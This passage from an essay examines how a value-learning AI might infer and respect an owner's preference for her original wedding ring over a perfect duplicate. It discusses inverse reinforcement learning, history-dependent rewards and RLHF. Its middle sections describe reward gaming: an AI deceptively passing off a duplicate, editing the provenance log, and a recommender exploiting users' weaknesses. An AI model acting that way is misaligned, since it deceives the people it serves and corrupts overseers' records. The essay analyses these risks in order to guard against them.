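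- **Resale:** She cares only about money. She reasonably sees a 75% chance of finding a buyer who will pay $1,200 more for the original, and otherwise expects the two to sell for the same price. Her premium is 0.75 × $1,200 = $900.

With β at 0.01 per dollar, all three models predict that she buys the original 88% of the time if it costs $700 more than the duplicate, 50% of the time if it costs $900 more, and 12% of the time if it costs $1,100 more. The AI could estimate the $900 very precisely from a thousand such choices, but it couldn't learn from them which model is right.

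Changing the situation would. The table gives the premium each model predicts.

| Situation | History | Residue | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dealer's offer | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| She learns that the original holds nothing the duplicate lacks | $900 | $0 | $900 |
| Nobody may ever sell either ring | $900 | $900 | $0 |
| Both of these changes | $900 | $0 | $0 |
| She learns that her husband carried the "original" for years, but it was never at the wedding | $0 | $900 | Depends on buyers |

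The second row assumes that buyers' beliefs stay the same. It also assumes that when the owner gives up her belief, she loses the feeling that came with it. People's reactions to a murderer's washed sweater are a reason to doubt the second assumption. If she still offers $900, she may value the ring's history, or the feeling may have outlasted the belief.

A real owner probably has mixed motives. Suppose her premium drops to $600 when she learns the truth about the residue, and to $500 when she also can't resell the ring. If the motives add up, the false belief accounted for $300 and resale for $100, and the AI has narrowed the dispute from $900 to $500.

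The AI can't get any further without a normative assumption, because a fourth model, the habit model, makes the same prediction as the history model in every row of the table. In the habit model, the owner doesn't value the wedding connection at all, but a fixed habit makes her choose as though it were worth $900. The $900 counts as a value in the history model, where it is part of her reward, and as a bias in the habit model, where it is part of her planner.

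If the AI asked her, she would say that she cares about the wedding, but her answer is also behavior and could be part of the habit. If the AI offered her a pill that would end the attachment, the habit could make her refuse it. Someone determined to defend the habit model can adjust it to fit any result.

That makes the habit model suspicious, but it isn't as silly as the teaspoon theory. A critic believes something close to it if he thinks the owner is following a useful rule in a case where it doesn't help. He might point out that her premium disappears when she has a week to think. Most people would take that as evidence of a habit, but only because they assume that slow choices reveal someone's values better than quick ones. That assumption is reasonable, but it didn't come from watching her. An AI can't decide between the two models from her choices alone, though it may be able to act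 sensibly without deciding.

### Building in likely mistakes

Researchers have tried to improve on Boltzmann rationality by giving an AI a list of mistakes to look for. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that allows for the possibility that people may have false beliefs, choose partly at random or discount hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounters give immediate rewards so much extra weight that they abandon their own plans. For example, they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes they take the $100. The program starts by treating every combination of tastes and errors within set limits as equally likely, then raises the probability of the combinations that best explain the choices it observes.

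In one example, a man on a simple street map heads for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store just before he gets there. If he had wanted a donut all along, he could have gone to a closer branch of the same chain. The program can explain his route by inferring that he preferred the cafe but gave in to temptation. In another example, someone chooses donuts on two trips and the cafe on one. The program gave a 59% probability that this person prefers the cafe, whereas a version that didn't allow for temptation inferred a preference for donuts.

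When Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This nearly even split is weak support for the program's answer. The program counts temptation as an error only because Evans and colleagues put it in the planner. Someone else could say that a person who smells donuts really does want one.

A program like this could handle the residue model, since false beliefs are on its list. It could also consider the habit model if someone added it, but the program would need a starting probability for that model. If it began with 70% for the history model and 30% for the habit model, it would end with the same figures, because both models predict every choice equally well.

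Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's errors from data instead of starting with a list. They simulated people with various biases moving around small mazes, and trained a neural network to imitate how those people planned. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, they assumed that each person plans the same way in similar mazes. They also assumed either that researchers already know what the person wants in some of the mazes, or that people are close to rational.

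They then scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals:

| Method | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume people are perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner, with some known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| Learn the planner, without that starting point | 3% |

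The method in the last row also predicted behavior best of the learning methods. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, this method correctly predicted 72% of moves in mazes with new walls, compared with 64% for the method that started from near-rationality. So an AI can become better at predicting what people will do while still knowing almost nothing about what they want. Shah and colleagues tested only simulated people, and found that their networks' imprecise planning canceled out much of the benefit of learning biases.

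*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the idea of known rewards by training a system to infer rewards directly from behavior, using tasks whose rewards researchers know or can label. This is practical for a maze, where researchers can decide where the reward is. To train a system on rings, someone would have to label each owner's attachment as a value or a bias, which is the judgment in dispute.

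### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Even if people are Boltzmann-rational, their behavior doesn't determine a single reward function, but the remaining uncertainty is mostly harmless. For example, we could add 10 points to the owner's reward whenever she puts the ring on and subtract 10 whenever she takes it off, with an adjustment for discounting. These changes cancel out over any plan, so she behaves as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of data can rule out changes of this kind.

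Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such differences don't affect which plans are better as long as the AI uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. They can matter a great deal in a new environment, and a duplicating machine creates one. Before the machine existed, the owner could keep a ring with those exact scratches only by keeping the ring from her wedding, so an AI that watched her for thirty years would have had no reason to ask whether she cared about having a ring with those scratches or about having the original.

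Skalse and Abate also studied what happens when the assumption about how people choose is wrong. Inference with a Boltzmann model still works if the guess about how noisy someone's choices are is wrong. But even a tiny error about how much the person discounts the future, or about what their actions lead to, can produce an inferred reward almost unrelated to the real one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the work on what behavior leaves undetermined about rewards to hyperbolic discounters, who are probably more like real people.

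These results about small errors describe the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much better. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, assuming Boltzmann rationality still recovered 80% of the reward on average, though the assumption was wrong for most of the simulated people. But a designer can't tell from the owner's behavior alone whether the owner's case is ordinary.

### Testing people and looking inside

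If watching isn't enough, an AI could change something and see how people respond. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study users who repeatedly choose among options and learn which ones succeed, while an AI sees only their choices. Suppose one user notices every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that succeeds 60% of the time will seem to succeed 80% of the time, so this user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does succeed 80% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method relying only on the choices can identify the biased user better than guessing would.

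Biechy and colleagues then let the AI make an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on it, while someone with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In simulations, this separated the two kinds of user within 16 to 27 rounds, with little overlap. The test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on what the user already believes. They also say that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real people, and that even 16 failures in a row would drive many users away.

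In the ring case, the AI could intervene honestly by teaching the owner how the machine works and then seeing what she will pay. But this kind of test can only expose a false belief. Biechy and colleagues assume that their users want successes and ask only whether the users perceive those successes correctly. Under the history and habit models, the owner has the same beliefs but wants different things.

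Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds cards that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want to win money and be judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same choice. If Alice were a computer program, anyone who read her code could see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's behavior, provided the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean. With a human Alice, researchers would have to find the equivalent of those labels in her brain.

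This might well distinguish an owner thinking about her husband's touch from one thinking about prices, but it is less clear that it could distinguish a value from a habit. Suppose neuroscientists found a process in the owner's brain that gives extra weight to anything that was at her wedding. They would still have to decide whether that process is part of what she wants or a distortion of it.

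## How should an AI that learns human values treat the preference?

An AI can't act on the owner's preference for her original ring unless it can represent that preference, and some common designs can't represent it.

### Giving the AI a way to tell the rings apart

Suppose a designer builds an AI that scores outcomes only by the present arrangement of matter. In one outcome, the original ring is on the owner's finger and the duplicate is in a drawer. In the other, the rings are swapped. Matter is arranged the same way in both, so they get the same score. No amount of data about the owner could teach this AI that she prefers the first. The designer has in effect treated her preference as an error, perhaps without noticing.

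Standard reinforcement learning comes close to this design because the reward at each moment depends only on the current state and action. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that such a reward can't easily express the desire to keep a promise unless the state description includes the relevant history.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a small example of the same limit, retold here with rings. A woman has a gold ring and a silver ring. She wants to wear one on weekdays and the other on weekends, but doesn't mind which she wears when. If a reward makes both plans best, then gold and silver must each be a best choice both on weekdays and on weekends. Wearing gold all week would then also be a best plan, although she doesn't want that. To rule out that plan, the reward would need to depend on what she wore earlier.

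One solution is to let rewards depend on the past. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) defines a decision process whose reward, R(s₀, s₁, …, sᵢ), depends on the whole sequence of states so far, not just the latest one. This reward can be higher when the owner is wearing the ring from the wedding than when they are wearing a perfect copy.

The other solution is to add provenance to the state. The designer could give the ring from the wedding a label of 1, which stays with it wherever it goes, and give anything the machine makes a label of 0. The reward can then depend on the label as well as the scratches. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) raises the question of whether the state has to change in this way when rewards depend on history, but leaves it for later work.

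Recording everything that happened to every object would be impractical. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how much an AI could safely forget. He merges two histories if they lead to the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any further step. Under his assumptions, this gives the smallest memory that still captures the person's preferences. His model concerns consumption over time, but the idea carries over to keepsakes. For example, an AI has to remember which ring was at the wedding, but it can forget which drawer the ring was in last March if the owner doesn't care.

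Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that inferring values from choices becomes even harder if a utility function can score whole histories in any way at all. A designer who lets rewards depend on history would therefore do better to record only a few kinds of provenance that people plausibly care about.

The label also has to be accurate. An AI learns about the past from evidence, such as the duplicating machine's log. If the designer rewards the AI whenever the log lists the ring as original, the AI can earn the same reward by editing the log as by looking after the ring.

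### Why an undetectable copy can earn more approval

Many AI systems learn from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, judging only what they can detect. A second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to score well on those predictions.

Suppose the ring has fallen down the drain, and a household AI learns from the owner's ratings minus a penalty for time and money spent. She gives 10 points for getting her ring back and 4 for an honestly labeled duplicate. The AI loses 3 points for calling the plumber and 1 for making a duplicate.

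| What the AI does | Rating | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers the ring | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Offers a duplicate and says so | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Passes off a duplicate as the original | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The deception scores highest if she never finds out. If she would give it a score of −40 on discovering it, and the chance of discovery is q, its expected score is 9 − 50q, which is higher than the score for recovering the ring when q is below 4%. Nobody can expose a perfect duplicate by examining it, so q depends on witnesses and records, and the AI may control the records.

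An AI with this incentive won't necessarily act on it, and one that has learned to be honest in other situations might be honest here too. But the general problem is well known. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the open problems of this kind of training, because a system can game ratings from people who can be misled. In the ring's case, a developer could reduce the incentive by checking some jobs against the plumber's own account before giving a reward. That would raise q and make the training depend on what happened to the ring as well as on how the owner felt. The owner's ratings alone can't do this, whether or not a swap she never discovers harms her.

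### Discounting feedback that looks biased

Horter and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different weakness of human feedback, which is that people's ratings reflect their cognitive biases. Most systems treat every comparison as equally reliable by using a single value of β, the number that represents how consistently people pick the better option. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model judge how likely it is that each human choice reflects a bias. They then set β for that choice with this formula:

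**β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))**

D is the judged probability of bias, θ is the level at which the discount begins, and k controls how sharply it begins. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, for example, a choice that is 10% likely to be biased gets a β of about 0.98, and one that is 90% likely to be biased gets about 0.02. The system learns a lot from the first choice and almost nothing from the second.

They tested this on questions that people often get wrong in known ways. In the Linda problem, for example, many people think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller at all. The researchers paired a correct answer with a biased one and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On about 29,000 cases, the model trained this way gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model without any of this training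 and less than 2% for versions trained with a fixed β.

The method depends heavily on how reliably the judge recognizes a bias. Compared with the fixed-β version, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognized less than 55% of the time.

These are good results for questions that have correct answers. We can prove by arithmetic that feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank tellers, but there is no comparable proof that a wedding shouldn't affect a ring's value. If the judge classified the owner's choice of the original as a bias, the system would learn almost nothing from that choice and might treat either ring as acceptable. The judge might well classify it that way, because researchers use "bias" loosely.

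Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism, but say they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. Experiments have shown that people are attached to originals, but not that this attachment is irrational, so it doesn't meet that standard.

A language model may also weigh an object's history differently than people do. *Who Owns That?* (2026) compares models' and people's judgments about who owns various objects. Both gave the maker a smaller share of ownership when the materials were more valuable, but the models reduced it less. In some scenarios, people seemed to put more weight on prior ownership, while models put more on whether other people endorsed the claim. This is only indirect evidence about originals, since someone can care about prior ownership without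 preferring an original to a duplicate. But it is a reason not to assume that a model acting as judge shares the owner's sense of what matters about a ring.

### Four ways to respond

An AI that represents the preference correctly still needs a policy for acting on it. It could do what the owner says, correct her, inform her and let her decide, or do what it thinks she would endorse on reflection.

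**Doing what she says** means calling the plumber when she asks for one. She knows far more about her marriage than the AI does, and she is the one paying. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, leans this way. A model may politely push back if a request seems to be against the user's interests, but it should remain "respectful of the user's final decisions". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if the company's models obeyed only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

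The policy works badly when the request is based on a mistaken belief. Suppose the owner believes that a trace of her husband's touch in the gold protects her from illness, and she asks the AI to spend $5,000 digging up the pipe. An AI that pays the contractor without comment helps her do something she would probably call off if she knew the facts.

**Correcting her** would help in that case, because she wants to stay healthy and the ring won't keep her healthy. The AI might refuse to pay for the digging, or keep arguing until she accepts a duplicate. But if she wants the ring because it was at her wedding, she isn't mistaken about any fact, and the AI would be replacing her values with its own or its developer's.

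To correct people's errors, an AI has to know what those errors are, and it could use the same knowledge to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate this with a simulated video recommender. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos and tries to get the user to watch to the end. Five numbers describe how well a video matches the user's preferences, and another five describe how well it matches the user's weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. With Δ_R as the distance between video and user on preferences and Δ_p as the distance on weaknesses, the chance that the user finishes the video is:

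**e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)**

The benefit to the user, 10 − 100Δ_R², depends only on preferences. A benefit of zero means that watching was no better than doing something else.

A recommender with full knowledge of the user that maximized completed videos got the user to finish about 77% of them, but left the user worse off, at about −2.4 per video. One that always chose the video the user would like best had a completion rate of only 46%, but left the user better off, at about +3. Gorman and Armstrong also tested recommenders that started with partial knowledge. The one given only the user's preferences did the least harm, while the one given only the user's weaknesses initially exploited them as fully as it could. They conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values.

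That conclusion follows partly from the model's stipulation that exploiting a weakness never benefits anyone. But it fits the trade in celebrities' possessions quite well. If a dealer's AI knows that a fan values a sweater's history, it has to find him a sweater with that history or lie about one. If it knows he believes that the star's essence remains in the sweater, it can also charge him extra for a sealed box that supposedly keeps the essence from escaping, which he wouldn't want if he knew the facts.

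Gorman and Armstrong would rather have an AI learn values directly than learn biases first and work out values from them. But it may be too late to keep AI from learning about human biases, since an off-the-shelf ChatGPT model picked out the more biased answer 98% of the time in one of Horter and colleagues' tests. Developers therefore have to restrict what an AI does with this knowledge. OpenAI, for example, tells its models never to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts.

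**Informing her** means explaining what the machine copied and what a search would cost, then letting her choose. An owner who wants only a residue can take the duplicate, and one who cares about the wedding can call the plumber. The AI doesn't need to know in advance which she is.

The explanation has to be precise. "The duplicate contains every physical trace that the original does" is a fact about the machine. "Nothing is missing from the duplicate" assumes the critic is right that it doesn't matter that the duplicate was never at the wedding. A persuasive AI could decide the matter with such phrasing while appearing to leave it to her.

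Information can also be unwelcome. A widow who is comforted by the thought that something of her husband is in the ring may not want a lecture on residues, particularly when no decision depends on it. OpenAI's guidance allows for some tact. It treats a flat "no" as the wrong answer when a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, since the user may be a parent with a child listening. OpenAI revised the guidance in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists a clarification of how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A reasonable rule for the ring would be to correct the widow's belief when she is about to spend money because of it, and otherwise to wait until she asks.

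If an AI asks about every mug and sock it might replace, people will start agreeing without reading the questions, a problem OpenAI also warns about. The AI could instead ask its owner once which kinds of things they consider irreplaceable.

**Doing what she would endorse on reflection** is most useful when nobody can ask her. If she is in surgery and a crew is about to flush the pipes, the AI has to guess. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modeling people as using their limited time and mental effort sensibly, and giving more weight to decisions they make after longer deliberation. If the owner turned down a duplicate after a week's thought, that is better evidence of what she would endorse than an immediate refusal at the jeweler's counter.

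But the owner can't check a claim about what a wiser version of her would want, and she might reach different conclusions depending on how she reflected. An AI with an incentive to save money could decide that her wiser self wouldn't mind a duplicate, and she couldn't show that it was wrong. This policy is therefore a poor reason to overrule her when she is available and has just said what she wants. OpenAI's guidance is similar in one respect, because models should assume, unless they have evidence otherwise, that users have a weak preference for things like self-actualization and the pursuit of truth. But models should never let this assumption override instructions.

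### Preferences or the standards of a role?

All four policies start from the owner's preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, because people construct them from more basic reasons and values. In their account, a person first evaluates the options in several ways, then weighs those evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then acts. The owner might judge that the original is connected to her wedding and that the duplicate is cheaper. If she has never decided how much money that connection is worth, the AI has no exact figure to discover.

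They propose that an AI should instead meet the standards of its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. This works well for the secret swap. A good jeweler gives a customer back her own ring without first deciding whether her attachment to it is a bias, and a household AI could follow the same rule. The AI could then rule out deception without settling the dispute about originals.

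Standards like this give less guidance on how much to spend on a search, and people who disagree about originals may also disagree about the standards. A conservator who follows the Venice Charter and a priest at Ise would write different rules for an AI that maintains old buildings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for it.

For the ring, the most defensible approach seems to be for the AI to tell the owner the relevant facts, do what she decides, and always be honest. This doesn't settle what the AI should do when it has to act before she can answer, or when she is unsure herself.

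### Deciding under uncertainty

Let p be the probability that her preference is a genuine value, V what keeping the original is worth to her if it is, and c the extra cost of keeping the original. If the preference is only a bias, assume that keeping the original is worth nothing extra. The expected benefit is then pV, and the AI should keep the original when:

**pV > c**

If V is $900 and the plumber costs $400 more than a duplicate, the AI should call the plumber if p is above 4/9, or about 44%. If questions about residue and resale have already reduced the disputed part of her premium to $500, p has to be above 80%.

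The AI can estimate V and c from prices and from what the owner has been willing to give up. It can't measure p this way, because her choices alone don't distinguish a value from a fixed habit. Someone has to judge what counts as a genuine value, and the owner has a better claim to do that than the company that built the AI. A developer who sets p to zero for everyone has chosen to correct people, even if the product never argues with them.

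The rule also leaves out that destroying an original can't be undone. Suppose a buyer offers $600 for the ring's gold and will melt the ring. The owner already has a duplicate, V is $1,000, and p is 50%. Keeping the original has an expected value of $500, so the rule favors selling.

But suppose she could store the ring for a year for $50 while she thinks about it, and the buyer's offer will still stand. If she concludes that she values the original, she keeps something worth $1,000 to her. Otherwise she sells it for $600. The expected value of waiting is 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $600 − $50 = $750, which is $150 better than selling now. In general, if w is the cost of waiting and the wait will settle the question, waiting is better than selling now when:

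**p(V − c) > w**

A year of thought might not settle the question. If r is the chance that it does, the left side of the inequality becomes rp(V − c). With these numbers, waiting is still worthwhile if r is above 25%. If nothing could change her mind or help her decide, storage would be a waste of money.

OpenAI's guidance favors reversible actions for similar reasons. In its example of a good response, a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover any that turn out to matter. The guidance also says models should balance this caution against doing the job quickly and well. The equivalent for a ring in a drain is to turn off the tap and leave the owner a message.

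This reasoning could also justify keeping far too much. If someone says each of her bottle caps might be worth a million dollars to her, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that she is right would justify spending up to $1,000 on every cap. The AI should base V on what she would actually give up to keep an object, and include storage space in the cost. It can then throw out most of the bottle caps and still refuse to let anyone melt the ring while she is in surgery.
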